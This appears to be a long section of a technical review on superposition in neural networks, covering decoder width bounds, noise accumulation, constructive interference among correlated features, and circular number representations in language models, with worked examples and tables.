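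With untied readouts, feature directions can overlap even more than "cat" and "happy" did without causing much interference. Garg and colleagues start with nearly orthogonal directions. They add one long shared vector to every feature direction and another, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every readout direction. If the shared vectors are three times as long as the original ones, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9. The readouts still work because each readout direction remains nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions. This construction requires more dimensions and longer vectors. If all vectors have a length close to one, an accurate readout direction must nearly coincide with its feature direction, and different features must be nearly orthogonal.

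### How wide a layer each decoder needs

The required width depends on the decoder and on whether decoding has to work for every combination of active features or only for typical ones. In the table, $k$ is the largest number of features active at once.

| Decoder | Guarantee | Width |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Small error for every combination | Order $k^2\log n$ is enough; order $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{n}{k}$ is necessary |
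| One linear map | Small error with high probability, for a fixed combination and random directions | Order $k\log n$ is enough |
| Sparse optimisation | Exact recovery for every combination | Order $k\log\frac{n}{k}$ is enough |

The nearly quadratic requirement in the first row comes from contributions with a shared sign. Garg and colleagues require every readout to be within $\varepsilon$ of the correct value. They show that random directions are sufficient if every overlap is below $\varepsilon/k$, since even $k$ contributions of the same sign then add up to less than $\varepsilon$. They also prove that if the layer is too narrow, then for any choice of readout directions, some feature's readout direction overlaps with at least $2k$ other feature directions by more than $\varepsilon/k$. At least half of these overlaps must have the same sign. If $k$ features with same-sign overlaps are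 active and no others are, they push the readout off by more than $\varepsilon$.

With binary features, a bias and a ReLU after the linear map hardly reduce this width, which must be enough for every combination of features. The ReLU makes superposition worthwhile in the toy models because they are trained to minimise average error, so they can fail on rare combinations, such as both features of an antipodal pair being present.

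For 100,000 features, an error tolerance of 0.5 and $k = 10$ active features, the construction by Garg and colleagues needs about 18,400 dimensions. For $k = 100$ it needs 1.8 million, which is more than the 100,000 needed to give each feature its own dimension. Neither the construction nor the lower bound proves that 4,096 dimensions are too few for 100 active features. The lower bound has an unspecified constant, and with these numbers its conditions hold only up to about $k = 17$. It shows how the required width grows and that at least one combination of features fails in a layer that is too narrow, but not that ordinary text ever activates that combination.

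Vompa's guarantee in the second row covers the typical case. For random directions, the probability that interference in one readout exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/(2k)}$. Adding up this probability over all $n$ features shows that all readouts are accurate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$d \;\geq\; \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

With the same 100,000 features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, about 1,350 dimensions are enough for $k = 10$ active features and 13,450 for $k = 100$. A layer with 4,096 dimensions is wide enough for about 30. Vompa acknowledges that the connection to language models is speculative, since the proof assumes uniformly random feature directions.

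Sparse optimisation reduces the width needed by relying on few features being active at once. A standard method, basis pursuit, finds the feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values that would produce the observed hidden state. Classical results in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, guarantee exact recovery if combinations of a few feature directions have roughly the length they would have if those directions were at right angles. Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability, but trained directions may not. The decoder must also know all the directions and solve an optimisation problem for each input. The guarantee therefore shows that the hidden state contains the feature values, but not that the next layer can extract them in one step.

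Matching pursuit, a simpler iterative decoder, removes interference nonlinearly. It finds the feature with the strongest readout, subtracts that feature's contribution from the hidden state, and reads the remainder. Suppose only feature 1 is active and feature 2 has a cosine of 0.4 with it. The initial readouts are 1 and 0.4, but subtracting feature 1 leaves a remainder of zero, so the decoder does not falsely detect feature 2.

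Vompa tested such decoders in sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Replacing hidden states in the language model Qwen3-4B with the reconstructions raised its loss by 0.100 with a one-step decoder and by 0.041 with 32 steps of matching pursuit. A different iterative method, which updates all feature values together, raised the loss by 0.098 after four steps and 0.132 after sixteen, so iteration alone does not ensure a lower loss. Vompa attributes the advantage of matching pursuit to its ability to remove the language model's few very large feature values before it looks for weaker features.

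### How noise builds up during computation

Computing new features takes more width than storing existing ones. The number of features a layer can store in readable form grows exponentially with its width. But Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that for a broad class of tasks, including pairwise logical operations, computing $m$ features requires at least on the order of $\sqrt{m\log m}$ neurons. The number of computed features can therefore grow at most roughly as the square of the width. Shi and colleagues point out that this limit applies to a network design that must handle every task in a family, so one particular task may need fewer neurons.

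In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate the width needed for the simplest computation, deciding for every pair of binary features whether both are present. Each pair has its own output unit, which adds the two readouts and compares the sum with a threshold. Without interference, the sum is 2, 1 or 0. Raising the threshold from 1.5 towards 2 leaves more room for interference in pairs with exactly one active feature, which far outnumber pairs with two. With 100 active features out of 100,000, for example, there are about 10 million pairs with one and only 4,950 with two. If the number of active features $k$ is tiny compared with the total $n$, the higher threshold reduces the width at which all outputs are probably correct from about $8k\ln n$ to $2k\ln n$.

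Making the average number of errors vanish takes up to twice that width, $16k\ln n$ or $4k\ln n$, because errors come in clusters when one feature has an unusually high readout, which can cause errors in many of its pairs. For random directions and 100,000 features, the full formulas of Li and colleagues give roughly 1,300 to 2,200 dimensions for $k = 10$ and 19,000 to 26,000 for $k = 100$, depending on the threshold and the error criterion. The formulas are approximations that become exact only for very large networks.

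That calculation allows one output unit per pair. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that far fewer neurons are enough if each one helps compute many pairs. Each neuron connects to a random subset of features and has a bias that makes it respond only when at least two of them are active. The construction checks a pair by averaging all neurons connected to both features. Other active features also trigger some of these neurons, but averaging reduces the resulting error. This method reduces the number of neurons only at enormous scale. Shi and colleagues note that for a million features, one factor in the width formula is already about $2.5\times10^{10}$.

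A second layer makes the problem worse because it receives the first layer's errors along with its results. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) trace these errors in a network where many small circuits share neurons and only a few circuits are active for any given input. In the first layer, signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones. In the next layer, the inactive circuits' weights process this noise and pass some of it back to the active circuits. The noise therefore depends on the total number of circuits as well as the number active.

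If inactive circuits passed on all their noise, each layer would multiply the error by roughly the square root of the ratio of total circuit neurons to network neurons. With ten times as many circuit neurons as network neurons, the error would grow by a factor of 3.2 per layer, or about 100,000 over ten layers. Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore require inactive circuits to be insensitive to small inputs, so that a ReLU sets most of the noise to zero. Some noise still gets through on neurons that active and inactive circuits share. This noise is the largest error in their construction, and it first appears in layer 2, so it cannot appear in toy models with a single computing layer.

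Hänni and colleagues instead insert a layer of ReLUs after each computing layer to clean up the feature values. For binary features, the cleaning amounts to rounding. A simple example is

$$g(x) = \text{ReLU}(2x-0.5)-\text{ReLU}(2x-1.5)$$

which turns every readout below 0.25 into 0 and every readout above 0.75 into 1. With noise of 0.16, readouts of 0.16 and 0.84 become exactly 0 and 1, so the next layer starts with clean values. A readout of 0.4 becomes 0.3, however, and noise that has already pushed a readout past the midpoint ends up further from the correct value. The network must therefore clean up before the errors become large. Their full construction performs the cleaning with fewer neurons than features, and it handles deep computations on almost all sufficiently sparse inputs at the price of twice as many layers.

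Rounding works because the correct values can only be 0 or 1. If a feature has graded strength, rounding would erase its weak values and make its strong ones indistinguishable. Hänni and colleagues leave such features to future work. They cite 2023 experiments on GPT-2 small in which small changes to a hidden state had very little effect on the output. A network that corrects errors should respond this way, but they consider the finding only weak evidence that GPT-2 corrects errors.

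## How correlated features help to reconstruct one another

A linear decoder can explain at most $d/n$ of the variance when features are uncorrelated, but the features of ordinary text are correlated. A page that mentions "December" is more likely than most to mention "Christmas", so one word is evidence for the other. According to Shi and colleagues' general formula for a linear decoder's error, this limit disappears when the features vary in only $d$ independent ways. The features' directions still overlap, but the interference can then contribute to the correct readout. Prieto and colleagues worked out how this happens and tested their explanation in autoencoders trained on Wikipedia passages.

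### Two features that always occur together

Suppose two features always occur together, each with value 1, and a network stores both in one dimension with $w_1 = w_2 = 1/\sqrt{2}$, as in the "confused feature" regime. Each readout is then exactly 1, and half of it comes from the other feature. The readouts would be wrong only if one feature occurred alone, in which case both would be 0.5.

Sharing a direction gives a total squared error of 0.5 whenever exactly one feature is present, while an antipodal pair with zero biases gives an error of 2 whenever both are present. The shared direction is therefore better if one feature appears alone less than four times as often as both appear together. If both features are present in 4% of inputs and exactly one in 2%, the expected error is 0.01 for the shared direction and 0.08 for the antipodal pair. For rare, independent features, the antipodal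 pair is better because one feature appears alone far more often than both appear together.

Correlation also affects whether the two features count as in superposition. If they always occur together, one decoder recovers both perfectly, because there is no need to tell them apart. In the example with 4% joint and 2% single occurrences, the shared direction gives each feature an $R^2$ of about 0.89, and every error comes from an input where only one of the two features occurs.

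Elhage and colleagues had already seen features merge in this way in 2022. In their correlated sets, all features were present or absent together, but each had its own random strength. If two merged features have values of 0.8 and 0.4, both readouts are 0.6. The network keeps the principal component, which is the combination along which the data vary most, and loses the difference between the features. They trained networks on three such pairs in two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, the six directions formed a hexagon with partners next to each other. As the features became denser, partners moved together and eventually merged. In larger networks, which had more room, features from the same set were nearly orthogonal to one another and overlapped mainly with features from other sets.

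Merging partners loses information here because the difference between them has high variance. Prieto and colleagues study data in which many features share a smaller number of patterns, so a network can let features reinforce one another and still keep them distinct.

### Interference that supplies the missing signal

Three words are enough to show how this works. Suppose "December" and "January" never occur in the same passage, and "winter" occurs exactly when one of them does. Two dimensions can hold all three words with these inner products:

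| | December | January | winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **December** | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| **January** | −1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **winter** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

For a passage that contains "December" and "winter", the readout of "December" is $2/3 + 1/3 = 1$, and the readout of "winter" is also 1. The readout of "January" is $-1/3 + 1/3 = 0$. All three are correct without a ReLU. The two words that are present reinforce each other, and their contributions to the absent word cancel.

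The arrangement is the 120-degree triangle from the toy models with one direction reversed and all three shortened. The reversal turns two negative overlaps into positive ones, which would be a mistake for independent features but works here because the features are correlated. In a passage with "December" but not "winter", the readouts would all be wrong: 2/3 for "December", −1/3 for "January" and 1/3 for "winter".

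Prieto and colleagues derive the general rule from a linear autoencoder with tied weights. Let $P$ be the matrix of inner products $P_{ij} = w_i \cdot w_j$.

1. By a classical result, the best such autoencoder projects the data onto their top $d$ principal components, so $P$ is a projection matrix.
2. The readout of feature $i$ is its own signal plus interference, $P_{ii} f_i + \mathcal{I}_i$. It also equals $f_i - \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the reconstruction error.
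3. Setting the two expressions equal gives $\mathcal{I}_i = (1 - P_{ii})\,f_i - \varepsilon_i$.
4. If the data lie entirely within the top $d$ components, the error is zero and

$$\mathcal{I}_i = (1 - P_{ii})\,f_i$$

The diagonal entries of a projection matrix lie between 0 and 1, so the interference never opposes the signal. It makes up the signal's exact shortfall, which is 1/3 in the three-word example. In the derivation, feature values are deviations from their averages. For ordinary values, the same expression gives the sum of interference and bias, so the interference and bias cancel when the feature is absent.

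Real data never fit into $d$ components exactly. The variance outside them produces the error $\varepsilon_i$, which can reduce the readout of a present feature or raise the readout of an absent one. Interference also reconstructs features less accurately on new data whose correlations differ from those in training.

### Why weight decay favours overlap

Weight decay penalises the sum of all squared weights, which for a tied autoencoder is the total squared length of its feature directions. In the projection solution, this total equals the number of dimensions, $d$. A network that treats interference as noise needs directions of length about 1 to preserve each signal, so its total is about $n$, the number of features it stores. The three-word example has a total of 2, compared with 3 for three directions of length 1.

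The difference grows with compression. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the totals are 1,000 and 10,000, so the average squared length in the projection is 0.1. If the data fitted the 1,000 dimensions exactly, an average word would contribute a tenth of its own readout and the other words would contribute the rest.

This comparison shows which solution weight decay favours, but not which one training will find. A network can also shrink its weights by dropping features, and a large reconstruction error can outweigh a reduction in the weight penalty.

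Prieto and colleagues make this argument for tied autoencoders, but it also holds for untied weights. If feature $i$ has a separate readout direction $v_i$, a signal of $w_i \cdot v_i = 1$ requires $\|w_i\|^2 + \|v_i\|^2$ to be at least 2. The minimum total squared norm needed to preserve every signal at full strength is therefore still proportional to the number of features.

### Twelve features on a circle

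To see when a ReLU network learns each solution, Prieto and colleagues generated data with twelve binary features arranged in a circle, like the months of the year. For each sample, they picked a month at random, shifted its position on the circle slightly, and made each feature more likely to be present the closer it was to the shifted position. With the default settings in their appendix, the chosen month is present about 95% of the time and the opposite month about 0.1% of the time. On average, about four of the twelve features are present at once, so the data are much denser than in most toy models.

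They trained autoencoders with and without a ReLU on these data, using up to twelve dimensions. The linear networks learned the top principal components, as expected, and with few dimensions the twelve feature directions lay around a circle. The ReLU networks learned the same arrangement with fewer than six dimensions, but with six to ten the features formed antipodal pairs instead. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension, without overlap.

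Six is also the smallest number of dimensions that can hold twelve features as antipodal pairs, with each pair at right angles to the others. This arrangement suits these data well because opposite months rarely occur together. Under the default settings, each feature is present in about 36% of samples, but two opposite features are present together in only about 0.5%, compared with 13% if they were independent. The ReLU networks therefore used constructive interference when they had too few dimensions for an arrangement with almost no harmful interference.

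The same thing happened with features whose correlations followed a figure of eight or a sphere. The linear and ReLU networks learned similar overlaps in two or three dimensions but different ones in higher dimensions.

### Words from Wikipedia

Prieto and colleagues built a dataset with more realistic correlations, called Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS). A bag of words records which words occur in a text and ignores their order. The dataset uses the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for each listed word that occurs in them and a 0 for the rest. There are 1,621,198 training samples and 180,133 validation samples. The network is the tied ReLU autoencoder from the 2022 toy models, so the correct value of every readout is known.

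With 200 dimensions, the learned directions formed clusters of related words, such as verbs, proper names and sports terms. One cluster, of science words, contained separate groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared when the experimenters added weight decay, as expected from the weight-norm argument. They judged the clusters mostly from two-dimensional maps, which can distort distances, but three mapping methods gave similar pictures.

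Even words that the network stored poorly, with an $R^2$ below 0.3, formed meaningful clusters. The network had learned which topic such a word belongs to but often failed to recover whether that particular word was present.

The months form a circle, like the circles that researchers have found in language models. In the Wikipedia data, "January" occurs more often with "December" and "February" than with "August", and the top two principal components of the twelve month features already show a circle. A ReLU autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions learns directions that form the same circle. Seasonal words also lie around the circle, with "Christmas" near "December", so "December" raises the readout of "Christmas". The contributions of all twelve months almost cancel when added together.

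A linear decoder recovered the months from this network with an $R^2$ of 0.98, and no two month directions were orthogonal, so the months are in linear superposition as Prieto and colleagues define it. Their definition accepts any overlap, however small, and the test used a newly trained decoder instead of the network's own readouts. The high score shows that a linear decoder can read the months accurately, but not how much the months reinforce one another. Frequent words may score well because they have nearly separate dimensions. In wider versions of the network, the month directions came closer to orthogonal, while the Roman numerals from I to X, which are rarer, still had an ordered arrangement.

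Two words can have overlapping directions even if they never occur together, because the overlap may come from other words that both occur with. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) removed every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia and computed 1,000-dimensional word vectors from what remained. The months (excluding "May", which is also a common verb) still formed a circle in the correct order. The circle survived because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December", and "beach" more with "August". These word vectors are computed from co-occurrence statistics and are not trained to reconstruct features, so the result describes their geometry and doesn't measure reconstruction error.

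### How context and the ReLU work together

Constructive interference can cause false positives. If "Lennon" and "McCartney" raise the readout of "Beatles", a passage that contains only the two surnames could produce a positive output for "Beatles". The networks limit this with a negative bias and the ReLU.

Suppose a word's own signal is 0.8, its usual context adds another 0.8, and the bias is −0.8. The readout outputs 0.8 when the word appears in its usual context, and 0 when either appears without the other. It therefore works like a logical AND of the word and its context, which is useful if the word rarely appears in other contexts.

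"Beatles" behaved much like this in the trained network. The word and the surnames of the band's members had validation $R^2$ values above 0.5, but the network could hardly reconstruct any of these words when the input contained that word alone. In 81% of the validation samples containing "Beatles", the other words brought the output closer to the correct value. When similar contexts occurred without "Beatles", the bias and ReLU suppressed the false positive.

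"Christmas" is more frequent and has a longer direction. Its output was 0.2 on its own, and context also improved the output in 81% of its samples. For "mbar", the abbreviation for millibar, words such as "barometric" and "inHg" improved the output in every validation sample. The bias that prevents false alarms also makes these words harder to detect in unusual contexts.

A single-word input is a somewhat artificial baseline because training samples contain many words at once. The network learns a negative bias suited to a lot of interference, and a word on its own gets the same bias without the context that normally offsets it. The comparison shows that this network needs context to reconstruct "Beatles", but not that a network without constructive interference would do worse.

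To estimate how common each kind of superposition is, Prieto and colleagues tested a network with 800 dimensions and counted a word as recovered if its $R^2$ reached 0.5. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition. Another 4,073, about 89% of the recovered words, were in non-linear superposition, meaning that a linear decoder was not enough to recover them. Presumably neither decoder recovered the other 5,405 of the 10,000 words. The threshold is generous, since an $R^2$ of 0.5 leaves half the variance unexplained.

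These counts do not divide words into those that benefit from interference and those that suffer from it. A word like "Beatles" can depend on its context and still need the ReLU, and a linear decoder can easily recover a frequent word with little help from other words. With longer passages, a linear decoder could reproduce more of the ReLU network's output, because these passages have more active words but vary along fewer principal components.

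### From autoencoders to transformers

The clusters and circles also appeared in autoencoders trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, so they are not specific to Wikipedia. Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer on WikiText-103 to output, at every position, the set of words that had appeared so far. Related words formed clusters there too, and the months formed a circle.

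This task still rewards the model for remembering every earlier word, much as the autoencoder's loss does, but a language model has to predict the next token and can discard whatever does not help. If "December" raises a "Christmas" readout in a language model, the effect on the loss depends on how later layers use that readout. The readout could improve a prediction about holidays or cause an error in a passage about winter weather.

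Tied weights are a further restriction. A later layer of a transformer can read a feature along a different direction from the one it was written along, and so ignore an overlap or even reverse its effect. Prieto and colleagues leave untied autoencoders and more realistic representations to future work. They also have no complete theory of when constructive interference prevails over filtering.

### Presence-coding and value-coding

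Some circles form without correlated features. Small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, arrange numbers in circles even when every pair of numbers occurs equally often. Prieto and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of feature.

A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat". A linear classifier can detect it, and its direction need not have any particular relation to other features' directions. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle, which a linear readout can recover. Plotting a few value-coding features against one another can produce a map or a circle without superposition. For example, the cosine and sine of an angle can have perpendicular directions and still place 113 numbers around a circle.

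In that case, the vectors for 5 and 6 are similar because the two numbers are close together on the circle, not because a "5" feature interferes with a "6" feature. Scaling also has a different meaning, since doubling the value of a presence-coding feature can represent stronger evidence for it, but doubling a cosine of 0.8 gives 1.6, which is not the cosine of any angle.

Prieto and colleagues tested this idea on two tasks in which each pair of inputs appeared only once, so the inputs had no useful correlations. One task was addition modulo 113, and the other was naming the direction, such as north-west, from one US city to another among the 1,000 most populous. On the second task, linear probes trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of others with an average $R^2$ of 0.98.

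The experimenters then removed parts of the learned vectors and measured accuracy:

| Part of the vectors kept | City directions | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.94% | 100.00% |
| Only the value-coding part | 93.16% | 93.99% |
| Everything except the value-coding part | 22.43% | 3.11% |

The value-coding part occupied less than 10% of the dimensions but preserved most of the accuracy. Removing it reduced accuracy to close to chance, which is 12.5% for eight equally likely directions and 0.9% for 113 possible sums. The remaining dimensions matter a little, since removing them raised the modular addition loss from 0.0001 to 0.1649.

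Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds of structure apart by checking whether the features' arrangement matches how often they occur together. It does for the months in their autoencoder, but it cannot for modular addition. The test is less decisive in a language model, where months have cyclic correlations and the model may also need to calculate with their positions, so both explanations could be true of the same circle.

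### Incidental and structural interference

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between incidental and structural interference. Interference is incidental when a network saves space by giving overlapping directions to unrelated features, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", which seldom occur together. It is structural when features overlap because they are related in the data, as days of the week might be. The researchers are concerned that methods which extract a list of separate directions discard such relationships.

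Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" are opposite directions on an axis at right angles to it. The features interfere within each game but not between the two games. A list of five vectors does not state this grouping explicitly, so they recover it from a matrix called the frame operator:

$$F = \sum_i w_i w_i^\top$$

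Multiplying a vector by $F$ stretches it by different amounts in different directions. An eigenspace is a set of directions that $F$ stretches by the same factor, the eigenvalue. When each feature's vector has length one, the eigenvalue is 3/2 in the plane of the triangle and 2 along the axis of the coin. The method calculates what share of each feature's squared length lies in each eigenspace. Features in different eigenspaces are at right angles and cannot interfere. The eigenvalues also give each feature's fraction of a dimension. For a feature in a single eigenspace, this fraction is its squared length divided by the eigenvalue, which is 2/3 for "rock" and 1/2 for "heads".

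Ivanov and colleagues prove that if these fractions add up to the number of dimensions, every feature lies entirely in one eigenspace. They trained 3,200 toy autoencoders with 1,024 features, 16 to 512 dimensions, and sparsity from 0 to 99%. Across the runs, the fractions added up to about the number of dimensions. The small deviations occurred mainly at high sparsity, where a few features spread over several eigenspaces.

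However, the method works less well for constructive interference. Reversing a direction leaves $w_i w_i^\top$ unchanged, so $F$ is the same for positive and negative overlaps, and the signs have to be recovered from the inner products. In the ideal projection solution of Prieto and colleagues, every eigenvalue is 1, so all features belong to a single eigenspace and the method cannot separate months from sports terms. Even in ordinary toy models, two orthogonal triangles share an eigenspace because they have the same eigenvalue.

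The weights also do not show why features share a space. Triangles and antipodal pairs form even in toy models whose features are independent, so a triangle of directions could represent "rock", "paper" and "scissors" or three unrelated features. Telling these cases apart requires data on when the features occur and how the network uses them. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that they have checked the condition for recovering the full geometry only in toy models, and that they have not directly measured whether features in other networks each lie in a single eigenspace.

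## Circles and curves that represent quantities

The circles that networks learn for modular addition are useful because angles can be added. The overlap between two directions on such a circle depends on the difference between their numbers, and a network can use these overlaps to score possible answers.

### Adding with cosines

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute $a+b$ modulo 113 and reconstructed its four-step method from the weights.

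1. For a few whole numbers $k$, called frequencies, the network represents $a$ by the cosine and sine of the angle $2\pi ka/P$. It does the same for $b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using identities such as $\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$.
3. Each candidate answer $c$ has an output direction that contains the cosine and sine of $2\pi kc/P$. Its dot product with the result of step 2 is $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/P)$.
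4. The candidate's score is the sum of these cosines over all frequencies.

For $5+4$ modulo 7, the correct answer is 2. With frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the scores are:

| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the neighbours 1 and 3 would each score 0.62, and the correct answer would score 1. The other two frequencies cancel the neighbours' high scores.

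Nanda and colleagues describe the cosines as interfering constructively at the correct answer and destructively everywhere else. In terms of readouts, the hidden state contains the correct answer's direction, and every wrong answer's score is interference from that direction. The seven output directions occupy six dimensions, with a cosine of −1/6 between any two. The triangle and tetrahedron in the toy models also have one more direction than dimensions and only negative overlaps.

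For a modulus of 113, complete cancellation requires 56 frequencies, or 112 dimensions. The trained network relied on only five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which require ten dimensions. If these five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the wrong answers average about −0.04, but the two wrong answers 16 away from the correct one score about 2.6. The gap is still much wider than with a single frequency of 1, where the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998.

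A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten corresponding directions from the MLP's output instead raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly.

Other networks learn different versions of this mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which networks without attention used about $P/2$ frequencies, enough for complete cancellation, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. Changing the training settings could also change the mechanism.

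### Addition in language models

Language models learn addition from ordinary text, where sums do not wrap around. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. It fitted the hidden states of numbers with a "generalized helix", which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. For example, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share one position on the circle of period 10.

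To check that GPT-J uses this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched its hidden states. They ran a prompt with the wrong first number, replaced a hidden state with one for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The original hidden state raised it by up to 8.34, a fitted helix with only nine components by 7.21, nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. The helix did worse than principal components on three of five other tasks, including integer division, so it probably does not capture everything the model represents about numbers. They also could not isolate the step that combines the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$.

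Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced much of this step in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Setting these 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the plane of one circle, where the vectors from its neurons add up to a vector at the angle for the correct sum.

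It may seem wasteful to have several periods when a circle of period 100 already gives every number from 0 to 99 its own angle. Suppose a later layer scored candidates for $6+8$ with one cosine per period, all equally weighted:

| Candidate | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 15 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
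| 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 3.12 |
| 114 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The short periods separate 14 from 15 and the longer ones separate 14 from 24, but no period in the table separates 14 from 114. Without period 2, the gap between 14 and 15 shrinks from 2.94 to 0.94. Similarly, when Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

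### Circles for days and months

Days and months also form circles in language models, and questions such as "Two days from Monday is" amount to modular addition. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders. They tested the models on all 49 combinations of a day and an offset of one to seven days, and on the 144 equivalent questions about months.

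| Model | Days correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2's results are about as good as guessing, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

To test whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to map the hidden state at the day's token to a point on a unit circle. They then moved this point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the hidden state with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the prediction towards the other day's answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state did. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the results indicated that the point's angle determines which day the model uses in its computation.

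The patching test shows that the circle carries enough information to identify the day, but it doesn't show that the model adds by moving around the circle. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses a different method. For "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 with the same neurons it uses for ordinary addition and later converts 14 to February. When they patched the part of the hidden state that holds the sum into an ordinary addition prompt, the model often output 14 and never a month. The probability of 114 also rose, as one would expect from periods that all divide 100. At the final token, where the model gives its answer, the probes did not reliably detect a circle of months or days until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues do not assume that other models work the same way.

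### Counting characters along a curve

When a text has a fixed maximum line width, a model has to predict each line break from tokens, without an image of the page. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, does this. The model counts the characters since the last line break, compares the count with the line width, and checks whether the next word fits.

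Averaging the hidden states after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 gives points on a winding curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. Linear regression recovers the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but a straight line would not be sufficient to represent the counts. Its 150 evenly spaced points would either be very close together or include some very long vectors, and normalisation removes most differences in length. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart with vectors of similar length.

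Ideally, the vector for each count would be similar to those of nearby counts and orthogonal to all others. This is possible in 150 dimensions but not in six. The best approximation in few dimensions keeps only the slowest waves of the ideal similarity pattern. For points on a circle in five dimensions, a simple version with equal weights gives two points separated by an angle $\theta$ the similarity

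$$s(\theta)=\frac{1+2\cos\theta+2\cos2\theta}{5}$$

The similarity falls from 1 at 0° through 0 at 72° to −0.25 at about 104°, then rises through 0 at 144° to 0.2 at 180°. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing", and the matching bends in the curve are its ripples. They identify ringing with interference in superposition. Ringing and the score of 2.6 for a wrong answer in modular addition both occur because a sum of too few cosines can't stay near zero everywhere away from its peak.

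Gurnee and colleagues also produced a rippled curve in a simulation without a language model. They let 100 points settle on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others.

The extra dimensions also let the model compare two counts. Each of the parallel heads in an attention layer multiplies the current token's hidden state by one learned matrix and an earlier token's by another, and the dot product of the results determines how strongly the head attends to the earlier token. If the character count $i$ and the line width $k$ were both represented along a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to $ik$, which grows with both numbers and does not peak when they are close. On a curve, a head can rotate one set of vectors relative to the other so that count $i$ lines up with a width slightly greater than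 $i$. The dot product then peaks shortly before the end of the line of text, whatever its width.

Gurnee and colleagues found such heads in Haiku. In the residual stream, the probe directions for count and width have a cosine of at most about 0.25, but after multiplication by one head's matrices, the best-matching pairs have a cosine close to 1. Ringing produces smaller peaks at wrong distances, but the softmax that converts dot products into attention weights suppresses them.

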